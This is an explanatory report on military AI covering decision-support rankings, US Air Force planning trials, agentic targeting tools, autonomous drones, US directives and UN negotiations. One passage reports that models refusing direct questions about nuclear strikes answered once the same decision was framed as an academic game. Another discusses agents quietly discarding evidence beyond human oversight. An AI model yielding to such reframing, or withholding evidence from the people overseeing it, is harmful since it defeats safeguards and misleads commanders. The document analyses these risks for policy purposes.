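No human staff took the same test, so the scores don't show whether people would have done better. The experts also disagreed about what counted as a pass. Four planners graded a sample, and their agreement score was 0.42, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The results are more useful for deciding which parts of a model's analysis need checking than for deciding whether a model should write it.

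Models sometimes refuse to plan at all. Claude Fable 5.1's content filter cut off mid-sentence every brief on one crisis and four of five on another. Refusals can also depend on how a question is framed. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes a game for nine models in which two fictional nations compete for a resource. Each side chooses a level of pressure from 0 (doing nothing) to 10 (a nuclear launch, which only one side can order). Several models refused when asked directly about using nuclear weapons, but all nine took part when the same decision was a move in an academic game. A headquarters therefore cannot treat a model's refusal as a safeguard, since a planner may get the advice by calling the crisis an exercise.

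### How a ranking can make the decision

Suppose software scores the brigade's three plans from 0 to 10 on speed, on sparing its own soldiers and on sparing civilians, then adds up the scores using fixed weights. The figures are invented.

| | Town bridge | Upstream crossing | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Sparing own soldiers | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| Sparing civilians | 3 | 7 | 8 |
| Total with weights of 50, 30 and 20 percent | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.5 |
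| Total with weights of 40, 30 and 30 percent | 6.0 | 6.3 | 6.0 |

With the first set of weights, the attack through the town ranks first. Moving ten percentage points of weight from speed to civilians puts the upstream crossing first. A small scoring error can also change the ranking. If the attack through the town deserves 8 for speed instead of 9, its total under the first weights falls to 6.1 and it drops to second.

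A commander who sees only "town bridge, 6.6" at the top of a list does not know that the recommendation depends on someone's view of how much civilian lives matter compared with a few hours. The commander can still pick another plan but has no particular reason to. If an engineer set the weights a year ago, the engineer largely made the decision then. The engineering students in the Tomahawk experiment often followed a faulty ranking even though they had the information to correct it, and this commander has less information than they did.

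An AI planning program can limit a commander's options by choosing which plans to display. It may generate 300 plans and show three, all of which cross the river tonight. A commander who sees only those three cannot choose the plan to hold the near bank, even if the program generated one. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) warns that when AI ranks, frames and narrows the information, the person it serves can turn from a decision-maker into a supervisor. Human staffs have always been able to steer a commander in a similar way, by presenting a favourite plan beside two bad ones. But a commander can learn over several months which kinds of plan an operations officer prefers, whereas everyone in the headquarters may miss a preference in a program's weights.

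When there is time, a fairly simple remedy keeps the ranking a form of assistance. The commander sets the weights before seeing any plans. The software then shows how much those weights would have to change for another plan to rank first, and gives a short list of the different kinds of plan it rejected.

### The Air Force's DASH trials

In 2025 the US Air Force began a series of trials called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Software developers watched air battle managers at work and had two weeks to build tools for them. The Air Force said that in the first round software made planning seven times as fast without adding mistakes, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025).

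| | Second round | Third round |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Match weapons to targets | Plan whole sequences of action, such as a long-range strike |
| Teams building tools | Seven | Seven |
| People working without AI | Three options in about 16 minutes | About 19 minutes |
| Software | Ten options in about eight seconds | Under a minute |
| Workable options, people | No figure given | 48% |
| Workable options, software | "On par" with people | 97% for the best tool |

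Major General Robert Claude, who gave the times for the second round, told Breaking Defense that the software's options "weren't necessarily completely viable". It made subtle errors, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. In an official account, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, Henley rated the same software as accurate as people. Both may be right. If people planned as poorly in that round as in the next, the software could have matched them and still made many mistakes.

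The figures of 97 and 48 percent come from Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, which covers the third round. They aren't a fair comparison, because one is the best result among the tools and the other is for human performance in general. Henley doesn't report who judged the plans, by what criteria, or whether the judges knew which plans came from software. The simulation also couldn't fully represent weather, so organisers added effects such as closed airfields by hand. Weather caused the one error Claude described, and a tool may score well if it rarely has to plan around weather. A participating officer, First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, called some of the output "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point, which sounds more like a description of ordinary useful software than of a planner that is right 97 percent of the time.

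More than half of the human plans were unworkable, which is also odd. The task may have been artificial or the time too short, or battle managers may produce many bad first drafts that colleagues later correct. In the last case, the software would have a smaller advantage over a full staff than over a first draft.

The published times cover generating plans but not checking them. If an officer needed two minutes to check each of the ten options from the second round, checking them all would take 20 minutes, longer than people took to write three options themselves. Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions for about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. Nobody can read 300 plans for one strike, so software has to pick the few that people see, which raises the ranking problem again. The trials show convincingly that software accelerates drafting, but how much it accelerates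 a decision that somebody has checked is still unknown.

In 2026 the Air Force moved on to combining tools. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) describes a two-week trial of several AI tools working together. In July, developers built modular tools that recommend what to do about a target and generate courses of action, according to the U.S. Air Force's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration*. *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) reports that researchers measured the crew's workload in that round and that government-owned software let competing companies' tools run side by side. It does not give a new figure for the share of plans that were workable.

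### What an agent adds

A DASH tool answers a person's question, while an agent receives a goal and works out which questions to ask. A planner might tell an agent to find a crossing that the enemy isn't watching. The agent would search a terrain database, find four possible sites and send a drone to photograph them. If one site was under cloud, the agent might drop it without consulting anyone, and the planner may never learn that the site existed. The agent might then ask a route-planning tool for driving times to the other three. It would check the result against the goal, repeat some steps if necessary, and return with a plan.

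*The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (Davidovic, 2026) identifies four features that make such agents useful to armed forces. They take the initiative, for example by tasking another sensor when they have too little evidence. They interpret messy information, and might work out that a radar reading of 45 miles per hour and a camera reading of 38 belong to the same lorry. They break a goal into smaller ones and reorder them as the situation changes. They also use memory, so an agent might raise its threat assessment of a quiet area because a similar radar pattern preceded an ambush the week before. All four save people work, and each involves a choice that an analyst or staff officer used to make. An agent can therefore replace people at many small tasks within a headquarters, even if a commander still approves every plan.

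### The Pentagon's Agent Network

On 25 June 2026 the Department of War (the Department of Defense, as renamed by the Trump administration) announced a set of such agents. According to its *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". The department's AI office runs the project with the US commands for the Pacific, Europe, and Central and South America. The companies involved include Lumbra and Palantir, the maker of Maven.

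The department states that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. Even if this is true, the agents could still decide a great deal. If they review 10,000 reports and propose three targets, a commander who picks one has selected the target, but the agents have ruled out everything else. The department promises rigorous testing, but its announcement doesn't specify when an agent must stop and ask, or how much a commander can see of the reports it set aside.

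Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) reported several doubts about such tools. Illia Pashkov, a technology company founder, thinks the speed is real but warned of a confident agent running "without a leash, a logbook, or a human who owns the call". Vishal Sikka, a former chief technology officer of the software company SAP, argued in 2025 that a language model does a limited amount of calculation for each piece of text it produces, so it cannot reliably solve problems that need more. An agent can partly avoid this limit by passing the calculation to ordinary software such as a route planner, but it still has to enter the right numbers. A Pentagon intelligence security official outside the project said that offices across the department were letting people build their own agents. The official said that tracking how each agent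 performs is a major challenge and that governing them all will be nearly impossible.

### The April 2026 targeting doctrine

On the day of the announcement, Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon had revised its joint targeting doctrine in April without publishing it. According to the report, which NDTV republished, the current practice is to keep a human in the loop, meaning that a person initiates actions. A new chapter on the future foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and says that the speed of war and rivals' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

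How much this changes depends on what "actions" covers. An agent that initiates a drone flight while an officer watches is doing routine work, and the officer can call the drone back. Initiating an attack under the same arrangement is delegation. The passages Bloomberg quoted do not distinguish between the two.

The document also warns that forces "must exercise caution to avoid over-reliance on AI output without human oversight", and that commanders remain responsible for following the law of war whatever tool they use. An appendix adds that "automation is not a replacement for human thinking or proactive communications". The doctrine calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines on decisions made with AI, but doesn't supply any. It also proposes using AI to compare data from several sources to confirm that the information about a target is true, which could make targeting safer. Such a check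 might have caught the old entry for the school at Minab.

Bloomberg described the revision as the most explicit sign so far that the Pentagon is focused on removing humans from life-and-death decisions. That is a strong reading, since the chapter discusses what the future "may require". A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions". This reply describes present practice, so it does not contradict the chapter. It also does not specify who decides which decisions are critical.

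### Can anyone oversee such agents?

Davidovic argues that people cannot keep control of agents built on language models that combine battlefield data or manage a battle where lives are at stake, though she accepts that some other military agents may be compatible with human control. She starts from the modest requirement that human judgment must be part of the explanation for why a strike happened. That explanation usually lies in the data, including which reports someone trusted or discarded and how they combined the ones they kept. If an agent does that work, a commander who approves the result is judging a selection of evidence that no person made.

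She compares the agent to a police officer who tells a prosecutor that the suspect was near the scene and owned the right type of gun, but leaves out a video that gives him an alibi. The prosecutor charges an innocent man in good faith. We would explain the mistake by what the officer left out rather than by who signed the papers.

Davidovic argues that monitoring the agent does not help. In her own summary of the paper, she writes that no one can follow in real time an agent that handles "thousands of data streams" and does not always respond in the same way. Another AI system would have to watch it, and the people supervising that second system would be judging whether the software works properly, not whether the target is a barracks. She also rejects the idea that testing an agent before deployment is enough, since it will revise its goals and memory in situations the testers never saw.

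People surely cannot monitor an AI agent's every action in real time, and advocates of human oversight mostly concede this. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that people cannot approve each action in a long chain. It recommends human decisions at defined points, with more of them where an action is risky or hard to reverse. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) describes agents whose many small actions are each nearly harmless but can have a severe combined effect, and it proposes limits set before deployment. Requiring fewer approvals may also improve the quality of review, since *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) notes that reviewers do worse when requests come too often or under time pressure.

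Commanders already delegate to people in a similar way, giving subordinates an aim, an acceptable level of risk and limits, and leaving the method to them. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) proposes treating capable machines more like these subordinates. Two months before her warning with Giordano, Annett took a related view in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power* (2026). She wants people to approve decisions that commit a force or risk escalation, but only to supervise where speed matters most, with legal limits built into the system. The comparison with subordinates is weak on accountability, because a captain who misunderstands an order can explain afterwards what he thought it meant, and a court martial can punish him if he ignored it.

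Whether limits work depends largely on who interprets them. Suppose an agent must ask a person "whenever civilians may be at risk". The language model has to decide whether a lorry with a mattress on its roof counts, so the limit depends on the judgment it is supposed to restrain. Davidovic makes this point herself and proposes, among other reforms, keeping parts of the controlling software outside the model's control. A rule in ordinary code, such as one that blocks any message to a weapon until a named officer has signed it, requires no interpretation, and engineers can test it. Such limits can control what an agent does, provided they apply before it acts. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) calls a request made after an irreversible act "notification rather than control". *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency switches and reversals may fail against fast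 agents whose actions nobody can undo.

Limits do much less to stop an agent from leaving things out, which is the problem in the story of the alibi. An agent that ranks a report about children low breaks no rule. People also tend to set limits against failures they can picture. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers who use agents, found that developers based the controls they set in advance on failures they had imagined or already met.

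To check what an agent leaves out, a headquarters could keep every report the agent discards and have analysts reread some of them. Many legal systems use a similar safeguard against dishonest police officers, requiring the police to keep evidence and hand it over, including evidence that helps the accused. But random checks can easily miss rare errors. If an agent discards 100,000 reports a day and 100 of them should have stopped a strike, analysts who reread 500 at random have about a 39 percent chance of finding any of the 100. For a 95 percent chance, they would have to reread about 3,000, which would take 50 hours at a minute each.

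Checking by target is more practical. Before a commander approves an attack, a simple filter could list all reports from the past month and within 500 metres of the site that the agent didn't use. If there are 20, an officer can read them in 20 minutes, and the commander's decision rests partly on evidence that a person has examined. This would answer much of Davidovic's objection for planned attacks on fixed sites. It would not help when the commander has only two minutes to decide, and it would miss an intercepted call in which someone mentions the school but gives no location.

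## Weapons that select and attack targets, and the rules written for them

In almost every case described so far, someone approved the particular attack, even if the approval took only 20 seconds. Some weapons can attack without such approval. Governments have debated these weapons for more than a decade and have written far more rules for them than for software that proposes targets.

### Two kinds of drone in Ukraine

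*Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reports that drones carry out roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides of the war in Ukraine. A pilot usually flies the drone using video from its camera. One strike takes three to six people, including a commander who decides whether to attack. They depend on a radio link that jamming, hills or distance can cut, and most drones that lose it crash or drift off course. The link is most likely to fail near the target, where the drone flies low and the defenders have their jammers.

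Terminal guidance is software that steers the drone through this last stretch. The pilot finds a target, such as a howitzer at the edge of a wood, and places a box around it on the screen. The software stores what that part of the image looks like, searches each new video frame for the closest match, and steers to keep the match in the centre. The drone can then finish the attack without the link. At 100 kilometres an hour, the last 500 metres take 18 seconds.

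With terminal guidance, the pilot chooses the particular howitzer to attack, but a searching drone selects it without the pilot. Before launch, people load a description of what the drone should attack, such as howitzers, and the boundaries of an area. The drone flies over the area, runs an object detector on its own video, and dives at something that scores high enough.

The evidence of actual use is better for the first kind. According to CSIS, software that recognises targets and helps with navigation is already routine in Ukraine. Air Force Times quotes Ihor Matviyuk, the director of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, as saying that an operator always commands the final strike, to protect civilians. Every other Ukrainian drone company that spoke to the reporter said the same. Manufacturers have an interest in saying so, and they cannot know what every unit does at the front. But Matviyuk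 also gave a technical reason to keep a person involved. He said automatic targeting finds fewer than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged, though he thought it would work better in a large offensive, when targets are in the open.

Russia's V2U is the best-known candidate for a drone in use that searches for its own targets. CSIS calls it fully autonomous and writes that Russia is already fielding such systems, but says in the same paper that nobody has fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy". These claims may be compatible, because CSIS uses "end-to-end autonomy" to mean that a drone plans its own route, navigates without GPS, finds and identifies its target, and chooses how to strike it. A much simpler drone could still choose its own target, so it seems likely that some drones in this war have done so, but there are no reliable figures on how many or what they hit.

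### Whether terminal guidance is delegation

Wood and colleagues discuss terminal guidance, which they call "last mile targeting", as a form of autonomy in weapons, separately from weapons that are autonomous for a whole engagement. Others would deny that it involves any delegation, because a person saw the howitzer, judged it to be a target and decided to attack. They would say that the machine only carries out the action, as guided missiles have done for decades, and that bullets can't be called back after firing either.

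The argument for calling it delegation is that the pilot may be unable to intervene after the lock. If a farmer walks up to the howitzer ten seconds later, a pilot with a working link could steer away, as the law requires when it becomes apparent that the expected harm would be excessive. Without the link, the attack continues regardless. The software can also lose track of the howitzer in smoke and lock onto a similar shape nearby, in effect choosing a new target.

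The pilot has therefore kept the choice of target but handed over the decision to continue. This matters little over 18 seconds, but it would matter a good deal if a drone could lock onto a parked lorry from ten minutes away. The label also depends on how the pilot chose the target. If the software draws a box around a blur and the pilot has two seconds to accept it before the link drops, the pilot chose in name only, and the attack is more like one by a drone that searches for its own targets.

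### Judgment exercised before launch

The user of a searching drone can still exercise judgment before launch. Blanchard and Bruun list the limits that designers and commanders can set in advance: the type of target, the area, and how long the weapon operates. Suppose a battery commander sends a drone to attack self-propelled guns within a 4 km by 4 km area of farmland during the next 20 minutes. Images from that morning show that the villagers have left and that only the enemy has vehicles of that shape. The commander doesn't know which gun the drone will hit, but has good grounds to expect that it will hit a gun and nobody else. The commander still delegates the choice of gun to the drone, but has judged the type of target and the area.

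The limit on target types works well for objects that are military by nature, such as guns and radars. It works badly for lorries, which may carry shells or flour. It works worst for people, because it is unlawful to attack a soldier who has surrendered or is too badly wounded to fight, and the description "man in uniform with a rifle" does not exclude such soldiers.

The limits on time and area matter because conditions change after launch. Suppose that, on average, one civilian vehicle that the drone would mistake for a gun enters the square every ten hours. The chance that one arrives is 3 percent during a 20-minute flight and 91 percent if the drone can wait for a full day. Now suppose that, after the commander has correctly judged the morning's images, fighting starts in the next valley and families flee across the square with tractors and trailers, so that six such vehicles pass through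 every hour. Even the 20-minute flight then has an 86 percent chance of meeting one.

Blanchard and Bruun are particularly concerned that legal assessments made before activation can become obsolete when surroundings change or the weapon operates for a long time. A link that lets someone cancel the attack would help, but armed forces want drones that search for targets partly for use in places where no link survives. In those places, the limits set before launch are the only safeguard, which argues for short flights. Landmines, which some writers count as the oldest autonomous weapons, show what happens without a time limit. The soldier who laid a mine may have been right that only enemy troops would use the path that week, but the mine can still kill a farmer 30 years later.

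### The dignity argument

Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, argued in a 2013 report that machines should not have the power of life and death over people. Blanchard and Bruun credit that report with spurring the current international efforts. The argument is that killing a person, even lawfully, requires someone to recognise that the target is a person and to take responsibility for deciding that he must die. A machine compares sensor data with a profile, so on this view it treats the person it kills as an object, even if he was a lawful target and the machine made no mistake.

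The argument does not depend on error rates, so improving the software does not refute it. It applies to attacks on people, but hardly to attacks on radars or incoming missiles.

One reply to the dignity argument is that ordinary weapons are no more respectful. An artillery crew that shells a map square never sees the people in it. Defenders of the argument answer that somebody at least decided to shell those people in that place, but a commander who sends a drone to search a square of farmland has also made a decision about a place, so the difference is one of degree. It is also unclear what the argument requires when the target is an object with people in it. A drone that targets howitzers will kill their crews, and it is doubtful that targeting the gun rather than the crew makes those deaths more dignified.

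Another reply is that if a machine would kill fewer bystanders than a frightened soldier, banning it sacrifices bystanders' lives to a principle about how enemy fighters ought to die. Someone who regards dignity as an absolute limit can accept those additional deaths, but should admit that the ban would lead to them.

The dignity argument also applies more widely than its supporters usually claim. If a person is entitled to have someone consider his case before killing him, an officer who checks that a voice is male and passes on the name has not considered it. Human approval didn't stop Israeli officers from calling low-ranking men "garbage targets". The argument seems stronger as an objection to killing people by profile, whether or not an officer approves, than as an objection to a particular kind of weapon.

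### The argument from unpredictability

A second argument does depend on how machines behave. To judge whether an attack is proportionate, a commander must be able to foresee roughly what the weapon will do. Blanchard and Bruun describe software that tends to fail in settings its designers did not anticipate, sometimes in ways that users barely notice until it has done serious harm. Joseph Chapa, a former officer and scholar of military ethics, told Congress in September 2026 that small changes in input can greatly change the output of statistical AI, according to Oliverio. A commander who cannot foresee an attack's effects cannot lawfully order it. The responsibility gap discussed earlier arises from the same unpredictability.

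Human soldiers are unpredictable too. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls a 2009 firefight in Afghanistan, when he led a platoon of US Army Rangers. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, and both his snipers and his machine-gun team reported movement. He authorised them to fire, and they hit the wrong position and wounded two Rangers.

Ramos concludes that machines should inform such decisions but never make them, because ground combat requires judgment about intentions that he thinks computers are inherently unable to provide. His story supports only part of this. As he says himself, a machine might have helped by pointing out a contradiction in the reports. The story also shows that an experienced leader with elite soldiers and air support can get the decision wrong, which a supporter of autonomous weapons could cite just as fairly. Ramos could, however,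 tell his commander at once that he had made the decision and was responsible for it, which a machine could not do.

A better reply to the argument is that a commander needs to know only how often a weapon goes wrong in the relevant surroundings, which testing can measure, and not what it will do in each case. Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work in uncluttered places such as the open ocean or high altitude, where there is less to confuse a sensor. But a software error, unlike most human errors, can affect many weapons at once. If an update makes a detector mistake tractors for guns, every drone that carries it will make the same mistake, whereas a sergeant who made that mistake would destroy one tractor. An average error rate from tests doesn't show this risk, which matters more as the fleet grows.

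### The tests in Directive 3000.09

The main US rules on these weapons are in the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012 and took its present form in January 2023. The directive defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator." A weapon that engages only targets an operator has selected is semi-autonomous. By these definitions, a searching drone is autonomous and a drone with terminal guidance is semi-autonomous.

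The people who command and operate either kind of weapon must be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to the use of force. AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, a summary in a database of AI policies, also lists requirements for testing and for people to be able to intervene if a weapon starts to behave in unintended ways. The directive makes the limits described above a design rule by requiring a weapon to complete its attacks within the time and area that its commander intended, or else to stop or ask for new instructions.

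According to the Department of Defense, senior officials must also review autonomous weapons before development and again before deployment, unless an exemption applies. One exemption covers supervised defences against sudden or massed attacks, which would probably include a Patriot battery in auto-fire mode. The 2023 revision of the department's guidance also created a working group to support these reviews, as DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reported.

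The directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", Michael Horowitz, who led the revision, told Breaking Defense (2023). Its stated aim in 2012, which the Federation of American Scientists quoted at the time, was to reduce failures that could lead to unintended engagements. It is mainly a rule about malfunctions, and it leaves open whether a machine that works perfectly should choose whom to kill. It also does not define "appropriate" levels of human judgment. Leaving the term undefined has some merit, since the right level is different when the target is an incoming missile than when it is a house. But because the directive sets no minimum, reviewers have little basis for rejecting a weapon.

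#### Why decision support falls outside it

Lavender and Maven do not meet the directive's definition because a person has to act before an attack can take place. Rosen and Anderson-Samways confirm in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the directive does not cover software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks courses of action.

The directive's definition depends on whether a person has to intervene, regardless of whether that person could have decided otherwise. Under it, an officer who presses "accept" without seeing any evidence has intervened.

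Other Pentagon guidance does cover such software, but it is weaker. A 2021 memo sets out six principles for responsible AI, including real-time monitoring. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials on ten of the more than 300 AI projects under way. The ten included tools that identify targets and support tactical decisions. Four officials said that their project's requirements were not aligned with the principles, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the project continuously after deployment. Some of the projects were at an early stage, which may partly explain these answers. The division that teaches the principles had filled three of its ten posts. The director of the review also pointed out that the principles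 come from a memo rather than a department instruction.

### The update due in September 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered a new version of the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the secretary of war 90 days, until 3 September, to issue it and requires a review every year after that.

The memorandum gives few details about what should change. The update must support the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command, and it must fit a policy whose first aim is faster adoption. That policy also requires systems to be controllable, which the memorandum defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. This requirement calls for supervision but would not oblige anyone to approve a target in advance, and the memorandum doesn't repeat the directive's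 phrase about human judgment. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the secretary to ask how the Pentagon would limit the risks if a revision shortened testing or reduced the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgment (Gallego, 2026).

No new version of the 2023 directive appears to be public, and two weeks after the deadline Oliverio still described it as the rule in force. The Pentagon may be late, or it may have issued a revision without publishing it, as it did with its targeting doctrine in April. The memorandum also ordered a classified annex on sensitive questions, which could contain rules that outsiders will not see. Until a new text is published, nobody outside the government can say whether the Pentagon still requires human judgment.

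The Pentagon is expanding its drone forces. CSIS notes that its autonomous warfare group had a budget of $225 million when it began in late 2025, and that the request for 2027 was about $54 billion, or 240 times as much. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that a planned command for such weapons is due to begin operating by 1 October 2027. The memo sets deadlines for nominating a commander and creating careers in robotics. According to the memo, the secretary can delegate his existing authorities if Congress does not pass the necessary laws.

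### What Congress might add

Congress could write the directive's standard into law, so that a secretary could not change it alone. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished in June. The bill would require "appropriate levels of human judgment", and the systems would need operator supervision, a way to intervene or terminate, manual control as a fail-safe, and records of the data and logic behind target selection. It would also make the directive's review process law, create a register of failures and near misses, and forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. A separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would go further and ban AI from nuclear targeting.

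NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a statement by Gillibrand that "lethal decisions require a conscience, not just an algorithm," but notes that the defence bill doesn't spell out what human judgment would look like. The bill's list describes the machine but says little about what a person must do. According to Liang, supervision and a means of stopping the weapon would be enough, so the bill would apparently allow weapons that attack unless someone objects. The committee also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

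But nobody can supervise or stop a drone that searches beyond the reach of its radio link, so a strict reading of the bill might exclude the use for which autonomy offers the most. That would depend largely on whether a drone still counts as supervised if someone was overseeing it until the jamming began.

The bill's rules also cover military AI more broadly, so the duty to record target-selection logic could apply to software such as Maven, depending on how the final text defines the systems it covers. That would be valuable, because the lack of such records has repeatedly prevented outsiders from establishing what software contributed to a strike. When Liang wrote, in the summer of 2026, the bill's passage through the full Congress was uncertain. The House committee's version was shorter and deferred more to the Pentagon.

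### The UN talks

States have discussed these weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose protocols restrict particular weapons such as blinding lasers. A group of governmental experts has worked on the subject since 2016, when it was set up. According to Blanchard and Bruun, by the group's November 2024 draft there was already common agreement on measures such as responsible chains of command, audit trails and ways to investigate harmful incidents. The group's latest text dates from September 2026.

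In October, the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, the First Committee, approved a resolution in which 163 states called for negotiations on an instrument. A review conference of the Geneva convention followed, ending on 21 November. It gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal force, including whether it should become a binding protocol, Anews reported. The UN Secretary-General had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a significant achievement and said a binding instrument was still possible.

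The United States and Russia opposed binding rules, according to a Swiss broadcaster's report relayed by Yeni Şafak. Most states wanted them. Some delegations also objected to the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop". The wording matters because a government that agrees to negotiate a treaty has accepted that there should be one. Russia has long maintained that existing humanitarian law is enough. The United States has favoured its own directive and voluntary commitments, such as the political declaration on military AI it launched in 2023.

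The ICRC wants a binding treaty that would prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target humans, and restrict the development and use of all others. The two prohibitions closely match the two arguments above. States could keep a drone that finds and attacks howitzers, within limits, but would have to give up one that does the same to soldiers. The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear mandate to negotiate, and the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots called the outcome "watered-down".

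The Geneva convention works by consensus, so the United States or Russia can block a binding protocol in 2028 as easily as in 2026. The 163 states could instead conclude a treaty elsewhere, as governments that had given up on consensus in Geneva did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Neither the United States nor Russia joined those treaties. A treaty on autonomous weapons reached this way would not bind the armed forces most likely to use them in large numbers, but it might still influence what their allies buy and what their manufacturers can sell.

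### Whether rules for weapons push delegation into software

Suppose an army wants to kill mortar teams and has a detector that can recognise them from the air. If it put the detector in a drone that searches for targets and attacks them, the drone would need a senior review in the United States and would be illegal under the ICRC's proposal. The army could instead run the same detector at headquarters. The software sends an officer a coordinate and a score, the officer presses "yes" within five seconds, and a drone with terminal guidance flies to the spot and attacks. In both cases the mortar team is killed because of the detector's score, but in the second a person has officially selected the target. The directive requires no senior review of this second arrangement, and a treaty limited to autonomous weapons might not cover it.

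There is no public evidence that an armed force has arranged its work this way to avoid a rule. The directive prohibits no weapon, so armed forces have had little to avoid except a review. They also have a practical reason to adopt decision support, which helps at stages of the cycle where a weapon is no use. A binding ban on weapons that target people would create a much stronger motive to do so to avoid a rule.

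The route through headquarters is also not fully equivalent to using a drone that searches for its own targets. It requires communications, so a ban on such drones would still make a difference at a front line where signals are jammed. Even an officer with only five seconds to approve a strike might notice a school bus or have heard that a ceasefire began at noon. Still, Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, was right to tell Congress that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control".

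#### Proposals to widen the directive

Rosen and Anderson-Samways want to add decision support to Directive 3000.09. They would name one accountable person in the chain of command for each engagement that uses AI to generate targets, require operators to review each machine-generated target carefully at every stage of the cycle, preserve readable records of the software's reasoning, and make legal review compulsory. They also want standards for buying such software and training for its users. These measures directly address nominal approval, but the word "carefully" is a weak point because a headquarters with a thousand nominations a day can comply on paper unless the rule also sets a minimum review time or a maximum number of targets. A language model's written reasoning also does not always accurately describe how it reached its answer.

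CSIS proposes redefining an autonomous weapon system to include any software that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it runs inside a munition or commands one. This would close one gap by subjecting software that assigns drones to targets on its own to the same review as a drone that chooses its own targets. Software with a nominal human approver would still fall outside the definition, because a person intervenes. CSIS then suggests that the directive would cover any agent whose actions can lead to a kill, which is far broader and might include a program that schedules tanker aircraft. Tan (2026) is more cautious, arguing in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the definitions need only an update.

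#### SIPRI's three options for international rules

In their SIPRI study, Blanchard and Bruun set out three ways for states to deal with the software internationally.

States could add decision support to the existing talks on autonomous weapons. Delegates have spent a decade discussing how people and machines share the work of targeting, so they would not have to start again. But they define autonomous weapons by what the weapons do, whether or not they use AI, while many of the problems of decision support come from AI and its data. Delegates might also miss what regulators have learned about AI in fields such as medicine and policing. The subject is also so large that they would have to either limit themselves to the few programs that most resemble weapons or have a discussion too broad to be useful.

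A second option is a separate process, perhaps a working group within the Geneva talks or a new item for the First Committee. It could examine issues the weapons debate has neglected, such as the mass surveillance that feeds these programs and its effect on human rights. It would need new experts, and agreeing on its scope would probably take years. It could also produce rules that contradict those for weapons. For example, a Patriot battery might fall under one set of rules in manual mode and another in auto-fire mode.

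States could also make no specific rules for decision support and rely on general principles for military AI. This is flexible and easy to agree on, but the principles would probably be too general to help a headquarters decide what to do about a list of 37,000 names.

Blanchard and Bruun think any of the three is defensible and recommend that states consider a dedicated process. The November conference strengthens the case for one. The expert group now has two years and a mandate about weapons, and at least two of its powerful members oppose binding rules. Extending the mandate to software that the United States already uses in every combatant command would give those members another reason to refuse.

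The talks on weapons could still narrow the gap without mentioning decision support. An instrument on autonomous weapons has to define when a person has selected a target. It could require that the person saw the evidence for that target and had time to reject it. Under that rule, the force attacking the mortar teams would be using an autonomous weapon, regardless of what the button at headquarters was called. The rule would be hard to enforce because outsiders cannot tell from examining a drone how long an officer looked at a screen. States would have to keep records of individual approvals and let outsiders read them, which none of the governments discussed here has offered to do.

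## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over permitted uses

A company that sells AI to an armed force can set rules in the contract for how the buyer uses it. Anthropic, which makes Claude, did this, and in February 2026 the Pentagon broke with the company over two of its rules. Most of the undisputed facts come from Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) in the US District Court for the Northern District of California.

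### Two exceptions in a permissive contract

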